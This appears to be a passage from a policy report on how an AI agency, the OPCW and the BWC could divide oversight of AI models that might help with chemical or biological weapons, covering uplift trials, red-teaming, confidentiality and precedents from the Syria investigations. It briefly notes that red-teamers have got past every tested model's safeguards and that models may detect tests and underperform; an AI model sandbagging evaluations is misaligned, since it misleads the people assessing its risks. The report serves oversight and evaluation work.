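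The BWC is more useful for screening DNA orders than for software. DNA is a physical product, and Alexanian and colleagues argue that Article IV obliges members to control it. They also argue that screening is compatible with Article X, because it stops dangerous orders and lets ordinary ones through. They recommend that members formally recognise screening as consistent with the BWC, set up a forum to work out good practice, and align their national rules. Every country that Alexanian and colleagues knew to have DNA companies listed dangerous DNA in its export controls, but domestic rules often covered only whole pathogens.

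Their recommendations would not need inspectors or new power over AI companies, which makes them easier to agree on than most proposals before the BWC, though they would still need consensus. They would not cover the synthesis planner's ordinary chemicals. For those, governments would have to rely on the CWC's controls and on chemical suppliers who know their customers.

### The nine pairings

The table assumes the AI agency has a 10^25 threshold and can only advise. "BWC" means the treaty's members and their support unit.

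| Tool | Body | Does the body cover it? | What could it ask for? | What could it do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | AI agency | No, unless its mandate names biodesign tools | A test before release | Advise the national regulator; after release, only issue warnings |
| Protein model | OPCW | Only in connection with toxins | A conversation with the researchers | Explain the CWC to them |
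| Protein model | BWC | The weapon, but not the software | Regulation by the researchers' government | Discuss it; consult or complain if a state seems to be misusing it |
| Synthesis planner | AI agency | No | Identity checks, if its mandate were wider | Nothing under the threshold |
| Synthesis planner | OPCW | Its misuse, but not the software | Identity checks and attention to signs of misuse | List the vendor and raise awareness; members can seek an explanation from a suspected state |
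| Synthesis planner | BWC | Only in connection with toxins | Regulation by the company's government | Very little |
| Assistant | AI agency | Yes | Early access and repeated tests with other tools connected | Recommend delay, safeguards or restricted access |
| Assistant | OPCW | Its misuse for chemical weapons | Partnership and information about safeguards | Advise the developer and alert national authorities |
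| Assistant | BWC | Its misuse for biological weapons | Regulation by the developer's government | Discuss it; consult or complain about a suspected state |

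## Who has the expertise

To judge whether the hypothetical AI assistant could help someone build a weapon, an agency would need people who test AI systems to run it and chemists or biologists to check its answers. It would also need someone who knows past weapons programmes and can judge whether a correct answer would bring anyone closer to a weapon.

The need for people who know the history of weapons programmes is easy to overlook. A good chemist can see that a procedure would work but may not know whether real programmes had trouble with that step. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had money and trained scientists and still failed to make an effective biological weapon. Someone who has studied why it failed will worry more about a model that helps with the hard steps than one that explains the easy ones.

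### How a test works

Testers combine several methods because each misses something. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report draws on two years of work with more than 30 models.

Expert question sets are the cheapest method. Specialists write difficult questions and keep them private so that no model can learn the answers in training. People with doctorates answer them to set a baseline, and then the model answers them, usually ten times. The institute has one set for chemistry and one for biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Its experts scored 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. By late 2025 the best models beat the expert score by up to 60 per cent, which in biology would mean about 61 per cent correct. They did even better on questions about what to do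 when an experiment goes wrong.

When AI models are tested against human experts, the experts need to be chosen and monitored as carefully as the questions are written. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks done on a computer, the organisers hired people with a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience and checked their CVs. Each expert received $200 a task and had up to five hours to complete it. The organisers also reviewed screenshots and compared the answers with AI-written ones, because an expert who secretly used a chatbot would make the models look less capable than they are.

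Some models refused every attempt at some of these tasks. A refusal shows that the safeguards work on that question, but not whether the model could answer it without them, so testers also want a version without safeguards.

An uplift trial, like the one in the invented chemical referral, compares volunteers who have the model with a control group who don't. The organisers should assign people to the groups at random, and ideally the person marking their work doesn't know who had the model. Without a control group, nobody could tell whether a volunteer succeeded because of the model or would have succeeded without it.

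In red-teaming, specialists try to get past a model's safeguards as an attacker would. The British institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, though the work is getting harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. An answer obtained this way may still be wrong, so a chemist or biologist has to check it.

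All these methods depend on the model performing as well as it can. Anterola and colleagues point out that recent models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that a model that detects an uplift trial may perform below its real ability. A biologist reading the answers would probably miss this, so checking for it is a job for AI testers.

### Recent results

Early trials found little evidence of uplift from AI models. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan an attack with or without a chatbot and found no significant difference between the two groups' plans, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). But RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, and a trial with 15 teams can detect only a very large effect.

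Trials since then have been larger or used newer models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, each worked either only with AI or only without it. The British institute ran a narrower trial, in which people without scientific training wrote a plan for a laboratory procedure.

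*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with novices in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants, mostly undergraduates, attended 39 four-hour sessions and worked through a series of harmless tasks without a teacher. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off.

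The most recent and smallest trial is a planning exercise described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI company Reflection published in November 2026. The exercise compared Reflection's new model, Beam, with the Chinese model Kimi K3.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | AI or internet only, on a computer | 4.2 times as accurate with AI (2.6 to 6.9) |
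| UK AI Security Institute | People without scientific training | AI or internet only, written plan | 4.7 times the odds of a workable plan with AI (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | AI or internet only, in a laboratory | 5.2 per cent completed the main tasks with AI, 6.6 per cent without |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 novices | Beam or Kimi K3, written plan | No material help from either model |

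If 20 per cent of people wrote a workable plan with the internet alone, multiplying their odds of success by 4.7 would raise that share to about 54 per cent. The figure would be 94 per cent only if the share itself were multiplied by 4.7.

AI helped novices a lot with computer-based tasks but much less, if at all, with laboratory work. This fits the long-standing view that laboratory work depends on skills people learn through hands-on practice. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

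The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because only four people with AI and five without it completed the main tasks. The trial could easily have missed a real difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. The British institute says that novices in its own unpublished studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it has given no figures that would allow a comparison. All these results come from models that are now at least a year old.

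Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert baseline, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, which may matter more in the long run. The novices were not getting the best out of the models, so uplift could grow as users become more skilled, even if nobody releases a better model, and a test before release would not capture that growth.

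The Beam trial shows how one participant can skew the results of a small trial. One person in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85 per cent of the group's combined score, while the others scored about 10 between them. Without that person, Kimi K3 would have looked nearly useless. Reflection acknowledges the problem and treats the trial as only one piece of evidence.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against comparing uplift figures from different kinds of study. It recommends reporting results separately for different users, because a lone novice mostly gains information, while an organised group can use the same information to mount a working operation. A state may gain little in relative terms because it already has specialists, but even a small improvement could matter when it also has the laboratories and staff to use it.

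There are far fewer results for experts than for novices. Anterola and colleagues consider expert uplift trials the most relevant kind of evidence on biological risk, but only Anthropic runs them, and outsiders cannot repeat them. In 2025 the company reported that biologists with doctorates scored nearly twice as high on a virology planning task with its Opus 4.5 model as with the internet alone. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts, who are most likely to use biodesign tools.

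There is even less evidence on chemistry, since all the trials in the table concern biology. In October 2026 the data company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark for chemical risks made with the US government's AI testing centre, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. A benchmark can measure a model's knowledge of chemistry, but not how much the model helps a person. The OPCW's specialists would be well qualified to help design a chemical uplift trial, if somebody else could run the model.

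### What the OPCW's working group recommended

The OPCW studied AI through a temporary working group of its Scientific Advisory Board. The group had 15 members from 14 countries. Its one-year mandate covered 2025, and its report appeared in March 2026. Three members sat on the board and 12 came from outside it, according to Hotchkiss and Mousannif's slides, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*.

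The group was strong in chemistry and reasonably strong in AI. Its members included a researcher from Google DeepMind, an employee of Chemical.AI, which makes synthesis-planning software, and an officer from the Austrian army's centre for defence against chemical and biological weapons. No member came from the British or American AI institutes. The group met in person three times, twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, heard 26 presentations, and met online every two weeks for most of the year. That was enough to survey the field, but the members had other jobs, and testing models was not part of the group's task.

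Most of its attention went to how the OPCW could use AI itself. Only one of its four subgroups concentrated on synthesis planning and automated laboratories, which led to the advice on software vendors and signs of misuse. The others worked on the OPCW's data, on identifying chemicals from sensor readings, and on training. Half of the 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own verification, staff and equipment. They include software that would:

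- read members' declarations and find inconsistencies in them, with a person checking the results
- help identify chemicals from laboratory measurements
- train inspectors in simulated chemical plants
- answer staff questions through a secure chatbot
- search for unknown chemicals that resemble known warfare agents, and for ways of making known agents from materials outside the schedules

The last item is the closest to weapons testing. It would give the OPCW some practice in judging what chemical AI tools can do, but the OPCW would be running tools it had chosen on its own computers, which is very different from examining a company's unreleased model.

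The group was frank about these limits. It told the OPCW that many of the important advances in AI happen outside chemistry, where the organisation has little expertise, and that no single study could stay up to date for long. It also stated that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though it could contribute to certification standards for the chemical field. (The members used Anthropic's Claude to help draft the report, so they at least had first-hand experience of a leading model.)

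The group recommends that the OPCW hire data scientists, data engineers and software engineers, and give all staff a basic understanding of AI. Five to ten of the OPCW's existing specialists should get advanced training in overseeing AI systems, and some could spend time in a data science team. The group used the IAEA's safeguards department as a model because it already has its own data scientists and software engineers.

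These people would build and run the OPCW's systems. A data engineer who can organise 30 years of declarations doesn't necessarily know how to break a chatbot's safeguards or run an uplift trial. Still, five to ten chemists who understood how AI models fail could read another body's test results critically. The recommendations would therefore prepare the OPCW fairly well for its part in a divided mandate, although the group did not intend this.

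### The trial in Trieste

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of some 150 science academies, organised the Trieste rehearsal for the BWC's proposed science mechanism. The rehearsal included both parts of the design, a meeting open to experts from every country and a smaller committee.

The partnership held an online version of the open meeting in November 2023. The smaller group met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024 to discuss AI, with 38 participants from 32 countries. After three briefings, the participants split into two groups to consider how AI might help or harm biotechnology, international cooperation and security. Participants could use what they heard but not say who had said it, which probably made it easier to speak freely.

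They agreed that AI-assisted protein design was immediately relevant to the BWC and deserved a temporary working group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists and AI specialists. They also suggested a short guide to AI for diplomats. They knew of no reported attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. They did not try to produce recommendations during the exercise, which is the hardest part of an advisory body's work.

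Their conclusions also aged quickly. The meeting's report listed several limits of biodesign tools, including that protein design did not scale up to anything as complex as a virus. That was fair in early 2024, but the AI-designed viral genomes of September 2025 made it outdated within 19 months.

### The British and American institutes

National institutions come closest to having all the necessary expertise. The AI Security Institute in London has about 100 employees, including former staff of intelligence agencies and AI companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes them as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers.

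The UK AI Security Institute's chemical and biological team studies both general-purpose AI models and specialised scientific ones. It also reviews AI companies' own risk assessments and advises the companies on biosecurity, according to the institute's recruitment notice *Research Scientist*. For weapons knowledge, the institute can turn to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The two agreed a partnership in 2025, according to Startups Magazine's *UK's AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security*. Scientists at the laboratory's Porton Down site identified the nerve agent used in the Salisbury attack.

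Britain has in effect divided the mandate within its own government. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that his department does not set the thresholds for dangerous weapons capabilities. The Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence share responsibility for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including defining those thresholds. The AI institute does research and gives advice. This is encouraging for supporters of a divided mandate, but the British bodies all answer to a prime minister who can quickly settle their disagreements, and an AI agency and the OPCW would have no shared superior to do that.

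The American equivalent, CAISI, is smaller. The Star reports that it will receive about $10 million in 2026, while the British government has backed its institute with £360 million since 2023. CAISI partly makes up for this by borrowing specialists. It leads the TRAINS Taskforce, which started with experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

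The Department of Energy brought in ten of its national laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which design nuclear weapons. The group's remit includes chemical and biological security. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified settings, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Weapons specialists can therefore use secret knowledge when they test a model, instead of having to leave that knowledge out.

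Both institutes have limits. The Star notes that the British one has no regulatory power and gets no information about how companies train their models. But the arrangement that seems to work is a small AI team with access to a government's weapons laboratories, and an international agency would have none of its own.

The European Union's AI Office instead hired a consortium to supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of advanced AI models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The members include the research group FAR.AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the risk specialists SaferAI, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. An international agency could do the same and start within months, but it would still need a few staff who could judge the contractors' work.

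### Who could hold dangerous results

Testing an AI model for weapons risks creates dangerous information even when nobody builds anything. The tasks show what the testers think matters, the model's answers may contain real help, and an attacker could immediately use any successful method of getting past the safeguards. The British institute does not publish the details of its high-risk tasks, and it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

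Some of this information is classified, meaning that a government has formally restricted who may see it. Some is unclassified but still hazardous, such as an answer that a model pieces together from published papers. An international agency could avoid most classified information by designing its tests without government secrets, but it would still encounter hazardous information, because any test that shows a model is dangerous produces some.

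National institutes control access by vetting their staff. The British recruitment notice requires Developed Vetting, a clearance "largely restricted to UK nationals". An agency with staff from dozens of states could not use a rule like that, and Britain or the United States would be unlikely to send it classified material. Close allies can cooperate more. ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* reported that a British agreement with Australia makes staff exchanges possible between their two AI institutes. But the two countries have shared intelligence for decades, which Britain has not done with China or Russia.

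The OPCW shows that an organisation with staff from many countries can keep some kinds of secrets. Under the CWC's confidentiality annex, each job description specifies what confidential information the employee may see. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The OPCW must give a member at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities on its territory. The Director-General must investigate suspected breaches and can waive an employee's immunity from prosecution in serious cases. According to the working group, the OPCW keeps sensitive information on computers cut off from outside networks, and any AI system it adopts would have to run on them too.

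States wrote these rules partly to protect the trade secrets of private chemical companies. An AI agency could copy most of these rules to protect AI companies' secrets, such as how they train their models.

The OPCW's confidentiality rules are less suited to hazardous test results. The OPCW mainly holds information that members have given it about themselves, and the rules stop that information from reaching others without good reason. The rules also require the OPCW to give members the data they need to be confident that everyone else is complying, but a dangerous test result may need to be kept from some of those members. A government with a secret weapons programme could nominate a loyal chemist for a job at the agency, and a promise of secrecy would not stop that person from reporting home.

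Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Starting in 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon. It would have shown inspectors only a yes or a no, because the measurements could have revealed how the weapon worked. The three completed much of the technical work, but the system never went into use.

An AI agency could try something similar. A national laboratory would run the dangerous part of the test and read the answers, while the agency's staff checked the procedure and received only the scores, which are much safer to share. But the agency would have to trust one government's judgement of what the answers meant, perhaps the government whose company made the model. Using harmless stand-in tasks would let staff of every nationality see everything, but it would be less certain that the results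 apply to real weapons.

It is probably safest to use stand-in tasks for most tests and have a small, closely vetted team handle the few results that look alarming. Member states would have to accept that most of them, and most of the agency's employees, would never see what that team reads.

### What hiring could fix

An AI agency would have to recruit AI testers whatever its mandate. Adding a chemical and biological team would then take perhaps a dozen more scientists. To test models itself, the OPCW would need AI testers, computers to run the models and the companies' agreement to hand the models over, and it has very little of this now.

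The OPCW would also find it hard to match the salaries that the British institute and AI companies offer, and it normally limits its professional staff to seven years. The institute pays most of its staff up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down offers worth millions from AI companies. Most leading AI companies run their own biosecurity tests, according to *BioTIER* (2026), so they compete for the few people who understand both AI and biosecurity. Chemists and biologists are easier to find and cost less.

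It seems easier for an AI agency to hire the scientists it lacks than for the OPCW to hire AI experts, at least if the aim is to run tests. If the OPCW only has to judge test results, it needs little additional AI expertise, and training a handful of its own chemists might be enough.

Hiring is a much less effective way to gain knowledge of past weapons programmes. The OPCW has inspectors who have watched member states destroy their chemical stockpiles and have investigated attacks in Syria, and an AI agency could borrow some of them. There is no comparable group of biological weapons experts outside national governments. The United States ended its offensive biological programme in 1969, and a scientist who joined the Soviet Union's Biopreparat at 25 in its last year would be about 60 now. Most of the people who study these weapons today work in national defence laboratories, and secrecy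 rules would still bind them if an international agency hired them at a higher salary.

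## Duplication and conflict between mandates

If an AI agency hired chemists and the OPCW trained some of its chemists in AI, two international bodies could give opinions on the same model. They might contradict each other, or make a company answer the same questions twice. The law rules out some of these conflicts because an international body can only take up subjects within its mandate.

### The principle of speciality

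Unlike a state, an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it. Lawyers call this the principle of speciality. The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) applied it to the World Health Organization (WHO). In May 1993 WHO's members had voted to ask the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The judges decided by eleven votes to three that they could not answer.

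An agency like WHO may ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion only if the UN General Assembly has authorised it, the question is a legal one, and the question falls within the agency's activities. WHO's request for an opinion on whether using nuclear weapons is legal failed on the last condition. None of the 22 functions listed in its constitution concerns whether a harmful activity is legal. The judges accepted that WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take measures to protect people. But those effects would be the same whether or not using the weapons was legal, so WHO did not need an answer to do its job.

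The judges considered several ways round this problem and rejected them all:

- An organisation can have "implied" powers, which its treaty doesn't mention but which it needs for its work. The judges did not think WHO needed this one.
- WHO's members had argued that prevention is the only remedy for the effects of nuclear war, and that prevention requires clarity about the law. The judges replied that WHO could work on prevention only through the functions it had.
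- A majority had voted for the request under the proper procedure. A correct vote cannot supply a power that the organisation lacks.
- The General Assembly had welcomed the request. The judges treated this as political support, which did not enlarge WHO's powers.

The judges added that the UN Charter leaves disarmament to the UN itself. Otherwise, any specialised agency could rule on any weapon that might interfere with its goals. The General Assembly had sent the Court a similar question, which the judges answered on the same day.

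### Applying the rule to an AI agency

Suppose a treaty requires an AI agency to assess the safety of advanced models and does not mention weapons. The agency finds that novices do three times as well at a task resembling weapons work when they use a certain model. Testing for this effect is like studying the health effects of a nuclear weapon, and it falls within the agency's mandate. The agency would probably also have the implied power to hire chemists to read the model's answers.

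If the agency then declared that Country A had violated the CWC by allowing the model's release, it would repeat WHO's mistake. The agency could do its safety work without that ruling, because the model is equally dangerous whether or not its release was lawful.

Some findings would be harder to classify, such as "this model is a chemical weapons risk." That could mean that the model gives people a lot of help, which the agency can measure, or that somebody has a purpose the CWC forbids, which is a judgement under the treaty. An agency with no weapons clause would be wise to report only how much help the model gives.

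The result would change if states wrote explicitly that the agency "may determine whether a model gives material help with a chemical or biological weapon, and whether a member has taken adequate steps to prevent it". The agency would then be using a power its members had given it. The Court's point about the UN Charter concerned the UN's specialised agencies, so it would have less force if the AI agency were independent and had a cooperation agreement with the UN, as the OPCW does.

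The clause would bind only the states that joined the agency, and it would not amend the CWC. The OPCW's Executive Council could still reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts. A better clause would also specify which questions the agency must leave to the OPCW. On biological weapons, the agency could refer such questions only to the BWC's members as a group.

An agency might also gain powers gradually. The International Court of Justice looked for an established practice of WHO ruling on the legality of weapons and found none, because one contested resolution was not enough. An AI agency that gave opinions on treaty compliance for ten years without objection from its members would have a much stronger claim to that power. Each organisation also decides in the first instance what its own powers are, so an agency could exceed them for a long time before anyone challenged it in court.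 Governments that dislike its opinions should therefore object early.

The same principle limits the OPCW. Its scientific advisers have said that it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it would need a new decision from its members, and perhaps an amendment to the CWC, before it could demand an unreleased model.

### The 2013 investigation in Syria

International bodies have shared weapons investigations before. On 19 March 2013, during Syria's civil war, a suspected chemical attack at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, reportedly killed 25 people. The Syrian government blamed its opponents and asked the UN to investigate. France and Britain asked for an investigation of this attack and others. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon set up a mission within two days of the attack.

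Syria had not yet joined the CWC, so the OPCW could not investigate on its own authority, but the CWC lets the Secretary-General call on the OPCW's resources in such cases. The mission's final report, which Ban sent to the General Assembly and the Security Council in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), describes how the organisations divided the work. Åke Sellström, a Swedish professor, led the mission. The OPCW supplied 13 people, its sampling procedures and its network of laboratories. WHO supplied five people for the medical work. WHO was therefore studying a weapon's effects on health, as the judges had said in 1996 that it could.

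The UN had already signed agreements on such investigations with WHO in January 2011 and with the OPCW in September 2012, so nobody had to negotiate these roles during the crisis.

Under the mission's evidence rules, inspectors sealed each sample or kept it in their possession until they handed it to the OPCW's laboratory, and every transfer had a receipt. The mission relied on other parties' samples only if it could verify who had handled them. Russia reported sarin, a nerve agent, at Khan al-Asal, and France reported it at Saraqib, but the mission relied on neither country's samples because it could not verify their handling. Russia and France were on opposite sides of the argument about Syria, so treating them alike made it harder to accuse the mission of bias.

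The mission investigated seven of the 16 attacks that governments had reported and concluded that chemical weapons had been used in five. It had "clear and convincing evidence" for the largest, at Ghouta on 21 August, and weaker evidence for the other four. It did not say who was responsible, because its mandate was only to establish the facts.

Combining the organisations' skills mattered at Khan al-Asal, where analysing samples alone would have given the mission almost nothing to report. The mission could not visit the site safely, and the samples it collected from survivors contained no trace of a chemical weapon. But interviews and records from five hospitals indicated sudden mass poisoning by the class of chemicals that includes nerve agents, and the mission found no other explanation.

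Sharing the work does not seem to have slowed the mission much. It assembled in The Hague on 2 April but did not reach Damascus until 18 August, because the UN and Syria were still negotiating access. It published its findings less than four weeks after the Ghouta attack.

### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

Syria joined the CWC later in 2013, but reports of chemical attacks continued. In 2014 the OPCW created a Fact-Finding Mission, which could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. In August 2015 the UN Security Council acknowledged this limit in *Resolution 2235 (2015)* and established the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible. The mechanism was set up for one year, with the possibility of extension.

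The CWC's negotiators had not planned for a special body like this. John Hart explains in *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria* that they intended states to use the treaty's own investigations and challenge inspections. They had not expected a country to join during a civil war, when its government did not control all its territory.

A panel of three ran the Mechanism. Its head had overall responsibility, one deputy handled investigations, and the other handled politics. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had to give the Mechanism all its evidence, and a written agreement covered confidentiality. The Mechanism had to give the OPCW any evidence it found of attacks outside its remit.

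The Mechanism was not a court and could not compel anyone to cooperate. It named a party only when it had enough credible and reliable evidence. It reached a conclusion in four of its first nine cases, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 October 2016 from the Secretary-General* (2016). It resolved two more in 2017. In all, it found the Syrian government responsible for three chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed at least 86 people. It found Islamic State responsible for two sulphur mustard attacks.

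The Khan Shaykhun finding led to the end of the Mechanism. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed a renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the Security Council received the report on that attack. The vote was 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*). Russia had wanted to see the report before deciding, while the United States wanted the renewal first. Alicia Sanders-Zakre reports in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* that Russia vetoed another renewal on 16 November and a 30-day extension on 17 November, the day the Mechanism had to stop work. A rival text that Russia supported got only four votes.

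Russia had complained that the investigators never went to Khan Shaykhun, and that the OPCW had analysed samples it had not controlled from the start. These complaints had some substance. The Mechanism considered a visit too dangerous, and someone had already filled the crater with concrete. However, DNA tests linked samples from third parties to people the OPCW had interviewed, and samples from the Syrian government also contained sarin. Russia had also left open whether it would change its vote after reading the report, which suggests that the verdict mattered to it at least as much as the methods.

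| | UN mission | OPCW Fact-Finding Mission | Joint Investigative Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | UN Secretary-General | OPCW | UN Security Council |
| Who took part | UN, OPCW and WHO | OPCW | UN and OPCW |
| Main question | Did someone use chemical weapons? | Did someone use chemical weapons? | Who was responsible? |
| What happened to it | Finished in December 2013 | Continued after 2017 | Expired in November 2017 |

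### Features worth copying

The UN mission and the Mechanism each had a named person in charge and produced a single account of its findings. An AI agency working with the OPCW would need the same. If they tested a model together, one official should be responsible for the description of the test and its results, even if the two bodies later drew different conclusions.

Agreed evidence rules would also apply to AI, although the details would differ. A test record would have to identify the exact version of the model, state which safeguards and outside tools were switched on, and show that nobody had altered the answers. Without these details, another body might believe the result but could not rely on it, like the UN mission when it received the Russian and French reports.

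Separating fact-finding from assigning blame protected the factual work. When the Mechanism closed, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission kept going, and the OPCW could still use the mission's findings when member states later gave the organisation itself the power to assign blame. An AI agency that published only its measurements might also survive a dispute about whether a government had broken a treaty. But the protection is incomplete, because Russia attacked the OPCW's methods as well as the Mechanism's verdict.

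The separation also does not make it easier to agree on blame. SIPRI wrote in its 2017 yearbook that presenting a case against a particular party in Syria, without governments arguing endlessly about whether the evidence was good enough, was harder than proving that chemical weapons had been used.

### What overlap costs

The most obvious problem with making one body wait for another is delay. Two women suffered mustard burns at Umm Hawsh in September 2016. The OPCW reported on the case in May 2017, and the Mechanism began its investigation later that month and published its conclusion in October, 13 months after the attack. By the time the Mechanism started, the site had changed too much for a visit to be very useful. A company that plans to release a model in a few weeks will not wait that long, so an AI agency and the OPCW would have to work at the same time.

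Double reporting burdens small developers more than large companies, which can hire people to fill in the forms. The company behind the hypothetical AI assistant might have to report to its national regulator, the European Commission and the AI agency, and also answer questions from the OPCW. Each of these bodies might define a serious incident differently.

Security is a more serious problem, because each extra report is another copy of a dangerous result that someone could steal. The Syrian investigations suggest a partial solution. The Mechanism began its last two cases with 2,554 files from the OPCW, so it did not have to collect everything again. An AI company could likewise file one report, which the agency would share with the OPCW under rules that the company knew in advance. Some repetition would remain, as it did when the Mechanism interviewed the two victims from Umm Hawsh a second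 time.

Contradictory findings let governments and companies choose the one they like. In April 2017 Iran and Russia proposed a new technical body to investigate Khan Shaykhun, and the OPCW's Executive Council rejected the idea. Hart reports that Canada accused Syria and its allies of introducing "competing processes" because they disliked the technical conclusions. A government whose leading company had failed an AI agency's test might similarly ask a friendlier organisation for another opinion. The best defence is probably to agree in advance on the rules for second tests and final decisions, as in the invented chemical referral.

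Overlapping bodies can also leave gaps. One paragraph of the Mechanism's mandate let it assign blame only for attacks that the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or considered likely. IDSA's *Investigating the use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* points out that this excluded the Ghouta attack, which the UN mission had confirmed instead. Ghouta was by far the largest attack that the UN mission had investigated, and the evidence for it was among the strongest for any case.

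An AI treaty could easily create a similar gap. If the agency could restrict a model only after the OPCW had confirmed a chemical danger, a model that designs proteins might get no attention from either body. The agency would be waiting for the OPCW, which might consider the model a matter for biologists. To prevent this, the treaty could make the agency responsible for every model until another body accepts responsibility for it in writing.

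### The value of a second check

A second body can catch mistakes. The OPCW's report on Umm Hawsh concerned an incident on 16 September 2016. The Mechanism interviewed ten more witnesses, studied the medical records and satellite images, and found two attacks. The women had been exposed on 15 September, and another shell had landed the next day, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 October 2017 from the Secretary-General* (2017). The correction did not change the OPCW's main finding, but the direction and timing of the shells helped the Mechanism work out who had fired them.

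A second check is worth much less if it relies on the same evidence as the first. The Mechanism looked for "circular reporting", in which several sources seem to agree but are repeating a single claim. For Khan Shaykhun, it considered eight possible explanations, interviewed 17 more witnesses and commissioned its own laboratory study.

A second test for dangerous AI models still helps if it shares some of the first test's weaknesses, but far less than if the two are independent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a test misses one dangerous model in five. If a second test is equally good and completely independent, and either can raise the alarm, both will miss only one in 25. But if half of each test's misses have a cause that affects both tests, such as a model that underperforms whenever it detects a test, both will miss about one in nine.

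Duplicate testing also causes more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags one harmless model in ten, two independent tests will together flag 19 in every 100. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a few more weeks of testing, but not if it automatically stops a release.

For chemistry, these figures favour having the AI agency run one careful test and the OPCW's specialists judge the answers separately. The two bodies would bring different knowledge, and the company would hand over its model only once. A full second test makes sense when the result is close to a threshold or the two bodies disagree, and it should use different tasks.

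In biology, no treaty body could provide a second opinion on the agency's tests. The agency could instead ask a national institute, such as the British one, to repeat the most worrying tests using the institute's own methods. An institute in the developer's own country would usually have the easiest access to the model, but other governments would trust one from another country more.

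## Legitimacy and the consent of states

Governments are more likely to act on a warning about an AI model if they accept that whoever issued it had the right to do so. An international body can earn that acceptance, or legitimacy, from three sources:

- Legal consent: states have agreed, usually by ratifying a treaty, to give the body the power it is using.
- Fair representation: the countries that a decision affects have a real say in it.
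- Effective results: the body does the job that states created it to do.

| Body | Legal consent | Fair representation | Effective results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | 193 members, for chemical weapons and the chemical industry | Every member can vote; council seats go by region and industry | Verified destruction of declared stockpiles; findings on Syria |
| BWC institutions | 189 members, for the ban but not for inspections | Any member can block a decision, but many send one diplomat | Hard to measure |
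| AI agency open to all states | None yet | Would depend on its founding treaty | None yet |
| Small AI agency with the United States and China | None yet, but it needs few ratifications | Poor for countries outside it | None yet, but it could examine most leading models |

### What states have agreed to

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so an AI agency would have to win over each government separately. This can take a long time even when the cause is popular. The Chemical Weapons Convention had 87 members when it came into force in 1997 and reached 193 only in 2018, when Palestine joined.

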